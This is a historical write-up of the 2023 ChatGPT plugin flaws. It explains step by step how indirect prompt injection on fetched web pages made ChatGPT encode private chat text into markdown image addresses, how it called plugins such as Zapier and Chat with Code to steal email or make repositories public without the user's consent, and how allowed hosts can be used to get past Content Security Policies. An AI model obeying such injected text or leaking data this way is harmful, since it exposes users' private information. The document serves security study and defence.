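# The 2023 ChatGPT plugin data leak through markdown images

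## ChatGPT plugins, markdown images and prompt injection in early 2023

In spring 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had a flaw that let a web page's author obtain the text of a stranger's conversation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it that May in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023). The attack combined ordinary features: plugins that brought outside text into a chat, a chat window that displayed images, and a language model that tends to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input. It required no stolen password or malicious software on the user's computer.

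### Plugins

OpenAI began rolling out plugins on 23 March 2023, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* reported. A plugin was an outside service that ChatGPT could call during a chat. A language model only produces text, so if that text describes a flight search, another program has to run the search. In its announcement, OpenAI called plugins "eyes and ears" for the model, though it admitted the analogy was imperfect.

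Twelve companies built the first plugins, including Expedia and Kayak for travel, Instacart for groceries and Slack for office messaging. OpenAI hosted two more, a web browser and a tool for running Python code, and published the code for another that searched a user's own files, notes and emails. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list, but the plugin store grew quickly. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 plugins that the store offered on 6 June.

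To make a plugin, a developer wrote two files about a web service. The manifest gave the plugin's name, a contact address, the login method and two descriptions of what the plugin did, one for people and one for the model. The API specification listed the addresses where the service accepted requests and the data each request should contain. In Kayak's manifest, which Iqbal and colleagues reprint in simplified form, both descriptions use the same sentence about flights, stays and rental cars. Kayak's specification for flight searches includes a field for the departure point and a note in plain English that Kayak will approximate the departure point if the request omits it. The model used such notes to compose its requests.

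ChatGPT could read the plugin descriptions because OpenAI put them in its context, which is all the text a model is given when it writes a reply. When a user enabled a plugin, OpenAI added its description in a message "invisible to end users", according to documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* In another thread, *How are the `ai-plugin.json` and OpenAPI spec converted*, a developer named Brian worked out that the manifest's description for the model could run to 8,000 characters, and mentioned that a user could have three plugins active at a time. So a chat with plugins opened with pages of text that the user had not written and could not see in the conversation, and some of that text was written by strangers.

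When the user asked a question, the model used the plugins' descriptions to determine whether one would help. If so, it chose the relevant address and filled in the data, sometimes adding details such as the user's country and state. OpenAI's platform then sent the request to the plugin's server, which processed it and returned a response that the model used to write its answer. Apart from a few steps such as logging in, the user and the plugin never communicated directly.

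Apidog's *The Open API is set as the Standard for ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), a software vendor's paraphrase of OpenAI's documentation, tells developers that plugin descriptions, requests and responses all go into the chat. It advises keeping them short because a model can only take in so much text at once. Putting responses in the chat also affects security, depending on who wrote them. Kayak's plugin returned lists of flights that Kayak had put together, while a plugin that fetched web pages, such as WebPilot, returned whatever the page's author had written.

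OpenAI has since withdrawn these plugins. Iqbal and colleagues note that they became "Actions", which worked in a similar way inside customised versions of ChatGPT. In 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins* describes a newer system with the same name, built partly on MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model through a shared standard. In OpenAI's *MCP server* documentation, a tool still returns its result to the model, which uses it to continue the conversation.

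### OpenAI's warnings and safeguards at launch

OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that this was risky. Its red-teamers, who attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, had found that plugins released without safeguards could "perform sophisticated prompt injection", which means slipping instructions into the text that a model reads. Such plugins could also send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information they received. OpenAI said these findings had shaped its restrictions on plugins and its decision to release them gradually.

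That warning describes the plugin itself as the source of the problem. A legitimate plugin can cause the same problem if it fetches a malicious page, and reviewing the plugin's developer doesn't prevent this.

Some of the safeguards restricted outgoing traffic. OpenAI blocked internet access for code run by the Python tool and limited its own browsing tool to GET requests. An HTTP GET request asks a web server for something, such as a page or a picture, while a POST request submits something, such as an order form. OpenAI reasoned that a browser confined to GET could retrieve information but could not carry out "transactional" operations, which are riskier. For POST requests by other companies' plugins, it required developers to add a user confirmation step. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the GET limit "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks."

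The caution was justified. A browser limited to GET requests can't fill in an order form, but it can still send information out, because every GET request contains an address and the address can include text.

### How a chat window loads a picture

ChatGPT writes its answers in markdown, a notation that uses punctuation for formatting. According to the guide from CommonMark, a project that maintains a standard version of markdown, an image starts with an exclamation mark. Square brackets follow, containing a few words to display if the image fails to load, and then round brackets containing the image's address. The address can be a full URL, so the image can be on any web server.

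The model produces only that short line of text. The chat window's software converts it into HTML, the language of web pages. In an example from a contributor to the CommonMark forum thread *Markup in alt and title*, the markdown image becomes an `img` element with the address in its `src` attribute. By default, a browser loads such an image immediately, without a click, even when it lies outside the visible part of the page, according to MDN's *&lt;img&gt; HTML image embed element*, a reference page for web developers. If images didn't load automatically, readers of a news site would have to approve every photograph.

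A news site's publisher decides which pictures a page contains, but in spring 2023 the ChatGPT chat window fetched any image whose address appeared in the model's text.

Advertisers have used automatic image loading for years. They put a one-pixel image, too small to notice, on a page so that the browser will request it from their server, and from that request they learn that someone has opened the page. Linux Pro Magazine's *A Close Look at Pixel Tracking* describes the method.

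A harmless example shows what such a request can contain. Suppose a web page includes a picture at this address:

`example.com/dog.jpg?note=good-morning`

The part before the slash names the server, and `dog.jpg` names the file. Everything after the question mark is the query string, which carries data to the server. Websites often use query strings for search terms or to request a picture in a certain size. If the server just stores a photograph of a dog, it will ignore the note and send back the same photograph.

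It will probably keep a record of the request, however. Apache is a widely used web server program, and in the common format that Apache's *Log Files* describes, the entry for this picture would look something like this:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [10/May/2023:13:55:36 +0000] "GET /dog.jpg?note=good-morning HTTP/1.1" 200 2326
```

The line starts with the network address of the computer that sent the request, or of a proxy in between. The two hyphens mean that the server has no name for the user. The time comes next, followed by the request in quotation marks, including its query string. The number 200 means success, and 2326 is the size of the picture in bytes. Many servers use a longer format that adds the site the request came from and a description of the browser. By default, a browser loading a picture from another site sends only the name of the site the user is on, so the log might show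 that the request came from a chat service but not which chat.

The owner of example.com now has the words "good-morning" in a log, and needed no special software to record them. The person looking at the dog has seen nothing odd. The log contains whatever text the writer put in the address, so a language model that has just read a private conversation could send parts of it to the site's owner by putting them there.

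### Instructions hidden in data

A model would be unlikely to write such an address unless something in its context, such as a web page, led it to.

Language models lack the separation between instructions and data that conventional software can maintain, as when a spreadsheet program treats a cell containing "delete everything" as text. The platform joins the user's request, the plugin descriptions and the fetched page into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, and the model continues that sequence. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow written instructions, but that they cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. Telling a model to ignore commands in fetched text makes it less likely to follow them but doesn't eliminate the risk. A model may also respond differently to the same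 text on different occasions, so one refusal is little evidence that it will refuse again.

Willison, a software developer, had coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Most early discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead place instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve for someone else, without ever accessing the victim's chat. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run a stranger's program.

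They list several ways the text could arrive. It could sit on a public web page, which the attacker might push up the search rankings, or come in an email that an assistant reads automatically. It could also be in a document in the user's files. OpenAI's announcement had described its file-searching plugin as having no external effects, with data authorisation and privacy as the main risk. That is a fair description of the plugin alone, but the plugin adds the passages it finds to the chat, so instructions in a poisoned document would enter the chat too.

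Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on mock applications and on a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat. They built the mock applications on OpenAI's models, gave them tools for searching, fetching URLs, reading and sending email, and storing notes, and fed them prepared content. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser and, with the user's permission, read the open page. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments on test pages, which browsers do not display, and kept the pages on their own machines so that the public would not come across them.

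In the best-known test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name but did not script the conversation. In one session a researcher, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user said he was a journalist, it asked what topics he wrote about and whether he used a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged him to follow a link containing a special code that it claimed to have generated from that name. Greshake told Vice that the injection was regular text on a website and "completely passive", and that it stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. In a note of 1 March, Willison (2023) called feeding chatbots arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

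The paper shows that the attack could work against a product already in public use, but not how often it worked, because the evidence consists of demonstrations and the researchers' observations, without success rates. Instructions hidden in software packages could influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, but they lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The attacks on Bing Chat were more robust. The chatbot usually followed the injected instructions for the rest of the session, and Microsoft's filters let through requests from a web page that they blocked when a user typed them.

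For the attack in that session to work, the user had to click the link. Greshake and colleagues saw that a click might not be necessary. If a model can run a search or fetch an address, they wrote, that read operation can itself carry information to the attacker. An image that loads automatically can also send information without a click, through a request from the user's browser.

### Three conditions for a leak

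According to Willison's 2025 essay, a system built on a language model can leak private data when it has access to that data, takes in text that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside. All three conditions are necessary.

If the chat contains no private information, the attacker gets nothing useful, even with a hostile page and a working image. The Bing Chat test got around this by having the chatbot ask for the private information. If the chat contains secrets but no outside text, the model has no reason to put those secrets in an image address. If the chat window loads no outside images and the model has no other way to send data out, a hostile page may still ruin the summary that the user asked for, but it can't leak the conversation.

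ChatGPT met two of the conditions before plugins existed, because users typed private information into it and its chat window loaded images. Untrusted text got in mainly when users pasted it, so an attacker had to trick them into copying a passage that contained the attacker's instructions. With a plugin that read web pages, users could let those instructions in just by asking for a summary of a page that contained them.

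## March to May 2023: chat text leaked through image addresses

### Text copied from a hostile site

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko described a trick of this kind that he had found in late March 2023. It began on a web page with a short script that added instructions for ChatGPT to the clipboard when a visitor copied some text. The visitor then pasted both into the chat. They might not notice the addition when pasting several paragraphs, though they probably would with a single sentence.

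The instructions made ChatGPT end its answer with a markdown image, a single transparent pixel on Samoilenko's server. ChatGPT put part of the conversation in the query string of the image's address, so the user's browser sent that text to the server when it loaded the image. In one test, he first had ChatGPT correct some Python code, and his server received the corrected code, a login check containing the password 123456. In another test, the instructions also applied to all later answers, and the server received each new question, including one about the world's tallest building.

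Samoilenko warned that the attack was harder than it sounded. Instructions that worked once could fail the next time. Success also depended on the topic of the conversation, whether the user's next message was a question or a statement, and where the instructions appeared in the pasted text. He found it fairly easy to extract the user's previous messages or code, but "very difficult" to extract passwords or API keys, the codes that identify a program to an online service. He suspected that text from much earlier in the chat would also be hard to extract, but had not tested this properly. When ChatGPT was slow, the user might also see something odd as the answer appeared bit by bit.

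Although he had trouble with passwords, one still leaked in his own test when he was only trying to extract the code that contained it.

The attack was public knowledge within weeks. Willison (2023) called it "ingenious" in a short note of 14 April, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, which shares Samoilenko's title. Samoilenko had tested the 14 March version of ChatGPT and left adapting the attack to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for later work.

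### The same leak through WebPilot

Rehberger found the flaw independently in early April, a few days after Samoilenko, and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. He told OpenAI that plugins, then available only to people from its waiting list, would make the attack possible remotely, without the user pasting anything. By his account, OpenAI replied after some discussion that image rendering was a feature and that it planned no changes.

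OpenAI began a wider release of plugins on 12 May 2023, according to Losey (2023) in *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*. Rehberger published his demonstration on 16 May, the date listed in the index of Embrace The Red, the blog he writes as wunderwuzzi.

The attacker writes instructions into a web page, or into a comment on somebody else's page. A user who has been discussing something private with ChatGPT then asks it to summarize that page. ChatGPT calls WebPilot, and the page's text, including the instructions, is added to the model's context alongside the private discussion.

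If the model follows the instructions, it summarises the earlier conversation, either alongside the page or instead of it. It URL-encodes the summary, replacing spaces and other characters that an address can't contain with codes such as `%20`, and adds the result to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The browser then requests that image.

WebPilot has finished its work by then, and it needed only the page's address. The user's own browser sends out the private text.

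In the demonstration, the text that left the chat included "TooManySecrets123", which Rehberger had typed earlier in the conversation. It looks like a password, the kind of text Samoilenko had struggled to extract. Rehberger posted a video of the whole attack. He reported no real victims and gave no success rate, and one demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reflects that distinction in *ATLAS* (2020), its public database of attacks on AI systems. The entry for this case, "ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration", dates from 30 October 2023 and breaks the attack into seven steps, from writing the instructions to the harm to the user. MITRE classes it as an "exercise", its label for researchers' demonstrations, rather than an "incident". When MITRE (2023) and Microsoft announced a batch of new entries that November, they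 listed this one as "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak". They described another case in the batch, a flaw in a program called MathGPT, as "mitigated after disclosure". The ChatGPT flaw had not yet been mitigated, because OpenAI did not begin checking image addresses until December.

An independent test soon after Rehberger's post had mixed results. For Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, a reporter added instructions to a copy of one of the site's articles and asked ChatGPT to summarise it through WebPilot. ChatGPT followed the instructions and called a second plugin. When the reporter pasted in text from Samoilenko's demonstration site, once with plugins and once with OpenAI's browsing tool, ChatGPT refused both times, saying that putting an image in every response was unsafe. The reporter thought ChatGPT might follow injected instructions half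 the time or less, but that even a 10 percent success rate would be enough for a criminal with many targets.

Those refusals came from the model, but the chat window still loaded images. Later in 2023, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that ChatGPT could be made to send out a summary of every exchange in a conversation the same way.

### Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat

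Rehberger reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April, the day before he wrote to OpenAI. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes his test, in which Bing Chat was reading a page that contained a secret and, elsewhere, text from an attacker. It chatted normally for two turns, then wrote an image whose address held an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with the secret. Rehberger included the delay to show how much control the attacker had.

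In this version, the attacker can use a comment or an advertisement instead of their own web page, as long as it appears on a page that also shows the reader private information.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on 15 June, just under ten weeks after his report, that a fix was in place. His earlier tests no longer worked. He did not know everything Microsoft had changed, but he could see that the fix included a Content Security Policy.

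A Content Security Policy is a rule that a website sends to the browser along with a page. It lists the hosts from which the browser may load each kind of content. A simplified version of Microsoft's rule for images would look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src th.bing.com www.bing.com edgeservices.bing.com r.bing.com
```

Rehberger found these four hosts on the list, and all of them belong to Microsoft. Bing Chat could still show the pictures it created for users. If the model wrote an image address on any other server, the browser would check the host against the list and refuse to load the image before sending a request, so the query string would never leave the user's computer.

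The policy is more reliable than training the model to refuse, because the browser applies it the same way every time, whatever the model has read and however cleverly an attacker has phrased the instructions. This let Microsoft stop the leak without solving prompt injection.

Microsoft also seemed to have blocklisted Rehberger's test domain. He remarked that he would have to move his tests elsewhere. An attacker could likewise evade the blocklist by registering a new domain, which wouldn't work against a short list of permitted hosts.

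The protection a Content Security Policy gives depends on what the hosts it allows will do with a request. MITRE records that Google's chatbot Bard had such a policy when Rehberger attacked it in 2023. He put a program to receive the data on Google Apps Script, a service that runs users' own programs at Google addresses, and the policy let the request through because Google owned the domain. Google fixed the leak without changing the policy, possibly by filtering the data in image addresses. In January 2026, Willison described a similar failure in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. Its policy allowed images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form will save data that arrives in a request. A hostile email could therefore make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form.

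An image policy also doesn't prevent leaks through links. In another of Samoilenko's examples, ChatGPT wrote the user's code into a link, which leaked the code if the user clicked it.

### Feature or vulnerability

OpenAI's position is known through Rehberger, who wrote in Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* that the company had triaged his report as "won't fix". He gives no reason beyond the statement that image rendering was a feature. There is a reasonable case for that view, though.

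OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to display images, so no safeguard failed when it did. In early April, the attack depended mostly on persuading someone to paste a stranger's text into the chat, and even Samoilenko agreed that users were responsible for checking what they pasted. Blocking images would have stopped one way of leaking data but left others, such as links. It would also have restricted ChatGPT more than it restricted Bing Chat, which could manage with images from Microsoft's own servers. A list of allowed image sources for ChatGPT would have had to cover any outside plugin whose answers included pictures, or those pictures would have disappeared.

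Samoilenko agreed with OpenAI that "vulnerability" was the wrong word, writing that the attack "doesn't take advantage of any vulnerabilities" and calling it a combination of tricks. Unlike OpenAI, he thought ChatGPT shouldn't be allowed to reply with markdown images at all, because they gave hostile websites so much more influence over its answers.

Rehberger called the leak a vulnerability. The best argument for his view is that OpenAI could control which addresses its own chat window loaded, while neither users nor plugin developers could screen every web page for hidden instructions. In *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Rehberger wrote that a fix in April would have been "pretty straight forward and cheap engineering wise". When Microsoft fixed Bing Chat, he added that such flaws rate as High on CVSS, an industry scale for vulnerability severity, but he didn't show how he reached that rating.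 According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, Anthropic had fixed the same flaw in its chatbot Claude while OpenAI's answer was still "won't fix".

His case became much stronger on 12 May, because it is harder to hold users responsible for text that a plugin fetches at their request than for text they paste themselves. Rehberger had already told OpenAI about this consequence. The existence of other ways to leak data was a poor reason to leave this one open, since a link at least requires a click. The need to show pictures from many servers is a better objection, but it affects how to restrict images, not whether to restrict them.

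Most companies have since fixed the flaw when somebody reported it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products in which Rehberger had found and reported it by the end of 2024, five of them from Google. He called it one of the most common security vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. GitHub fixed it in Copilot Chat by no longer displaying markdown images from untrusted domains, as Willison noted in June 2024.

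The disagreement about the word has continued, and companies have not always been consistent. The security firm Checkmarx reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a later image leak in Copilot Chat because it didn't consider it a vulnerability. Google's Gemini does not render external images. Yet in November 2025 Willison quoted a researcher who said Google had flagged their report of a markdown image leak in Antigravity, its coding tool, as "intended behavior". Meanwhile, Google's page on Antigravity bugs listed data exfiltration through prompt injection as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

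### Rehberger's proposals

Rehberger's post of 16 May also suggested changes to the design of plugins. He saw no clear reason for a plugin to have access to the whole conversation. The problem arose because the text a plugin returned joined the full chat history. He wanted plugins to run separately, without access to the history or the ability to call other plugins. A model that read a hostile page under those conditions would have no private chat text to put in an image address.

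If the result goes back to the main chat as ordinary text, the attacker's instructions may go with it. Rehberger pointed to Willison's idea of using two models to deal with this. One controls the tools and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

He also suggested making images a dedicated feature, so that ChatGPT would no longer automatically display markdown images in its answers. It could, for example, list links as references after the main message. This is a smaller change than isolating plugins, and it would have stopped the automatic request even when a prompt injection had succeeded, though the user could still click on a malicious link.

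Rehberger thought that plugins also needed a "security contract" setting out what data each one received and who was responsible for what. He noted that OpenAI recommended keeping a human in the loop, but people had little or no control once they started using plugins. Until that changed, he advised them to use plugins only with data they fully trusted. That advice is hard to follow with a tool for summarising web pages, since the user would have to read the page first and might still miss hidden instructions.

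## May to July 2023: one plugin made to trigger another

Besides the image leak, Rehberger's post of 16 May described how a web page fetched by WebPilot could make ChatGPT call another plugin that the user had enabled for a different purpose. Rehberger saw this as a variant of cross-site request forgery, a well-known attack on websites, and tentatively suggested calling it cross-plugin request forgery.

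### The confused deputy

Both attacks need a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The outsider needs no access of their own.

In the web version, the deputy is the browser. Suppose someone logs in to their bank. The bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests so that the bank can recognise its customer. In another tab, the customer opens a page that submits a hidden form to the bank. The browser attaches the cookie, and the bank treats the request as coming from its customer unless it has taken precautions. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* gives the example of a page that changes the firewall settings on a visitor's router.

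The hostile page normally can't read the bank's reply. The browser's same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading what another site returns unless that site allows it. If the page requests the customer's balance, the balance reaches the browser but not the page. A forged request is therefore dangerous mainly when it changes something, such as by transferring money. Banks can block forged requests by putting a secret value in their own forms and rejecting any request without it. The hostile page can't read the form, so it can't copy the value.

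With plugins, ChatGPT is the deputy. It can call every plugin enabled in the chat, and it may follow an attacker's instructions in a page it has just read. If those instructions make it call a second plugin, that plugin's reply enters the same context, and the instructions can also make ChatGPT send the reply to the attacker. Requests that only read data are therefore also at risk, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out. For example, an attacker could steal a document through a plugin that can only read it.

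A same-origin policy for plugins would have been awkward, because OpenAI wanted plugins to work together. For example, a user planning a trip might want the arrival time from a flight plugin included in a request to a hotel plugin.

### Expedia, Zapier and Chat with Code

Rehberger's first example was mild. A user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and text on that page made ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin.

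The test by Tom's Hardware also used Expedia as the second plugin. The reporter had inserted a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii into the copied article. ChatGPT told him that he had mentioned wanting such a flight, though he hadn't, and used Expedia to find three, with booking links. The model had treated the page's request as the user's. The attack cost the reporter no money, because he would still have had to click a link and book the flight. Rehberger agreed that an unwanted flight search wasted little more than time and tokens, but he pointed out that a page could just as easily contain a request for a grocery plugin to buy bread.

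His next demonstration used Zapier, a service that links other online services. Its plugin let ChatGPT read a user's email, Google Drive files and Slack messages, among other things. On 19 May, Willison (2023) shared Rehberger's screenshot of the attack in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*.

The attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to visit a page through WebPilot. Following instructions on the page, ChatGPT called Zapier, retrieved the user's latest email and summarised it in 20 words. It URL-encoded the summary and added it to an address on the attacker's server. Then it called WebPilot again to fetch that address, which sent the summary to the server.

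In this leak, WebPilot's server made the final request instead of the user's browser loading an image, so a Content Security Policy like Bing Chat's wouldn't have stopped it. The attack could also take an email the user had never mentioned in the chat, whereas the image leak three days earlier had taken text from the conversation itself.

The attack was visible in the chat, where ChatGPT wrote that it would find the latest email, summarise it and encode the result. An attentive user might have noticed, but ChatGPT went ahead without waiting for approval.

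Chat with Code was a plugin for working with GitHub, where programmers store code in collections called repositories, which can be private or public. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a demonstration in which a web page made ChatGPT use the plugin to switch all of a user's private repositories to public. Anyone could then download the code from GitHub, so the attacker didn't need an image or a page fetch to get it out. According to Rehberger, a page could also use the plugin to create repositories or steal private code.

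He gave no success rates for these attacks. He suspected that a single plugin might be enough for an attack if it could both bring in text written by a stranger and act on the user's account. He was still investigating this when he published the GitHub demonstration.

### What OAuth added

An attacker gains little from forging a request to a plugin that only looks up public information. Zapier and Chat with Code could do more because users had connected their accounts to them through OAuth, a standard for letting one service act on a user's account at another with the user's permission.

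When a user set up such a plugin, ChatGPT sent them to the other service to log in and approve the connection. The service then issued a token, a code that stood for the user's permission, which ChatGPT included in its later requests. The user never had to give ChatGPT a password, which is the main advantage of OAuth. But the token, like the bank's cookie, shows only whose account a request concerns, not whether the user wanted the request or a web page prompted it.

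Rehberger downloaded the descriptions of all 445 plugins then in the store and found that 51 used OAuth. He looked for OAuth because a plugin that used it probably acted for the user or had access to personal data. He tested only a few of the 51, so the figure isn't a count of vulnerable plugins. Among those few, he found more plugins that a web page could misuse, in some cases to steal secrets or run code on other machines.

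Some plugins also had OAuth faults that could let an attacker intercept or redirect tokens. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* describes how the security firm Salt Labs later found such faults in ChatGPT and several plugins. Fixing them was necessary but couldn't prevent cross-plugin request forgery, in which ChatGPT sends a genuine token to the right service.

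### Asking the user first

Zapier fixed its plugin quickly by requiring users to confirm requests. They had to do so on Zapier's own website, while logged in.

A confirmation link in the chat would have been much weaker protection. ChatGPT could open links through a browsing plugin, so instructions on a hostile page could have made it open the confirmation link too. ChatGPT sometimes asked for the user's permission in conversation, but this wasn't enough either, because the injected text could include an instruction not to ask. Zapier's login kept the decision out of the model's control, much as the secret value in a bank's form keeps it out of a hostile page's control.

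In the forum thread *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a developer named Saif, who was concerned about a plugin that gave access to email, wrote that approving each request on another website made the experience worse. He asked whether anyone had found a middle ground. Nobody in the thread had, and one reply said that developers would already be using easy solutions if any existed.

OpenAI's criteria for the plugin store required a plugin to get the user's confirmation before taking an action and named Zapier as an example, according to a reply in the forum thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*. Plugins that took actions also had to use OAuth. OAuth identifies the account, and confirmation shows that its owner wants the action.

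Taken literally, however, a rule about actions doesn't cover reading an email. The Zapier attack read one message and fetched one web address, without changing anything in the user's account.

On 13 June, OpenAI gave similar advice to developers building their own applications. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a way for any developer to let a model choose and call outside tools. OpenAI acknowledged that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted data from a tool could make a model take unintended actions, and said it was working on the risk. In the meantime, it advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users to confirm steps such as sending an email, posting online or buying something. Willison (2023) observed that OpenAI had acknowledged prompt injection without naming it. Rehberger thought the exploit was probably his,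 although OpenAI credited nobody.

The advice about confirmation was sound, but the advice about trusted tools was less useful for anything that reads the web, since even a trustworthy plugin can fetch a malicious page.

### Was the rule enforced?

Rehberger didn't think so. Chat with Code was in the store even though it could change a user's repositories without asking. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little response. He had also been writing to plugin developers, but some never answered, and some of the web addresses they had supplied no longer worked. He argued that OpenAI needed to fix the problem in ChatGPT instead of leaving it to every developer, because so many new plugins were arriving.

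A Reddit user who had enabled Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, a public or private note attached to a repository, without being asked, apparently by accident. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and within hours OpenAI had removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation. Embrace The Red welcomed the decision but noted that other plugins were still vulnerable.

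No attacker seems to have been involved, but a confirmation step would still have prevented the unwanted issue. Such a step protects users from a model's own mistakes as well as from attacks.

In July 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company reviewed plugins before listing them and was exploring ways to make it easier for developers to provide confirmation. This is compatible with Rehberger's complaint, because Chat with Code passed OpenAI's review despite the rule.

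Iqbal and colleagues found other signs of weak review in their study of the store. OpenAI prohibited plugins from putting instructions to ChatGPT in their responses, but the responses of a plugin called AI Agents had a field for them. PlaylistAI asked users for money, although OpenAI didn't allow developers to charge. Another plugin's description contained spelling mistakes, which the store's criteria ruled out. These problems are small, but a reviewer could have spotted some of them just by reading the description. They also say that one person reviewed every plugin, but they base this on a tweet about having to test hundreds of plugins personally, which is fairly weak evidence.

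### The study of the plugin store

The researchers began with attacks known from other platforms that run third-party software, such as phones and web browsers, and listed those that could apply to plugins. They checked this list against the manifests and API specifications of the 268 plugins in their sample and a few later ones. When a plugin looked capable of harm, they installed it and tried it in ChatGPT, then revised the list based on what they found. They finished at the end of July.

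The researchers didn't attack anyone, and they counted any plugin that showed a risky capability, whatever the developer's intentions. They found 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone hijack a user's account at another service, and 12 that could take over requests meant for another plugin. Only two could influence what ChatGPT sent to another plugin, the category closest to cross-plugin request forgery. That count is a poor guide to how many plugins Rehberger's attack could have reached, because the instructions in his demonstrations came from a web page and the plugins themselves weren't malicious.

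Several of the examples show what happened when plugins shared a conversation. AMZPRO, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction for ChatGPT to reply in English. With the plugin enabled, ChatGPT answered a request in Urdu in English, even though it hadn't called the plugin. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use Expedia for any travel question. When the researchers also enabled two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which they preferred.

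The researchers also gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health details, then asked it to arrange travel through a plugin called Magic. Magic's developer had stated in the plugin's instructions that it didn't need personal information such as names or email addresses, but ChatGPT sent the details anyway. So a plugin could receive private data from earlier in a chat even without an attacker.

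To prevent this, Iqbal and colleagues recommended running each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined protocol for passing information between them. Browsers similarly separate websites but let them exchange messages. The recommendation is similar to Rehberger's proposal for isolating plugins. A flight plugin and a hotel plugin could still cooperate, but the messages between them could carry an attacker's instructions.

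The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but had determined that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plugins at risk, as well as the platform. At least one plugin's developer told them that it had also reported its plugin's problem to OpenAI, since only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI hadn't fixed it.

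### The end of plugins and what replaced them

OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023, the day it presented GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build. Security doesn't appear to have been the reason for phasing plugins out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said plugins lacked "product market fit", in an interview that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take down. Users could start new plugin chats until 19 March 2024 and continue old ones until 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

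In GPTs, actions replaced plugins, and ChatGPT itself asked for confirmation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* explains that a developer can mark an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as "consequential", which requires ChatGPT to ask the user every time. For other operations, ChatGPT offers an "always allow" button. If the developer doesn't mark an operation, ChatGPT treats it as consequential unless it is a GET request.

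This moved the confirmation step into the platform, as Rehberger had wanted. Most operations that change something now required confirmation by default, even if the developer was careless. Microsoft adopted the same marker for its 365 Copilot assistant, according to its *API plugin confirmation prompts*. But the default is weaker for operations that only read data, and a user who chose "always allow" for an action that fetched their email would not be asked again.

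OpenAI has since changed the system again. In December 2025 it opened ChatGPT to apps submitted by outside developers, according to its announcement, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). On 9 July 2026 it replaced the app directory with a plugin directory, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins* (Timms, 2026). The new plugins can combine connections to outside services with written instructions for a task, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant. OpenAI is also retiring GPTs, with the change scheduled for 11 December 2026 for most of the affected Enterprise customers, according to its *GPTs ChatGPT Enterprise version*.

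The rules for the new plugins address several of the problems from 2023. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid tools from telling the model to call another plugin, and forbid descriptions like Expedia's that steer the model away from competitors. Developers must label each tool according to whether it only reads, whether it can do irreversible damage and whether it can reach arbitrary destinations. The third label matters for a tool like WebPilot, which only reads pages but could send an email's contents to any server while doing so. Labels don't replace human confirmation for irreversible operations, according to the guidelines. The guidelines apply to plugin developers but not to people who write web pages.

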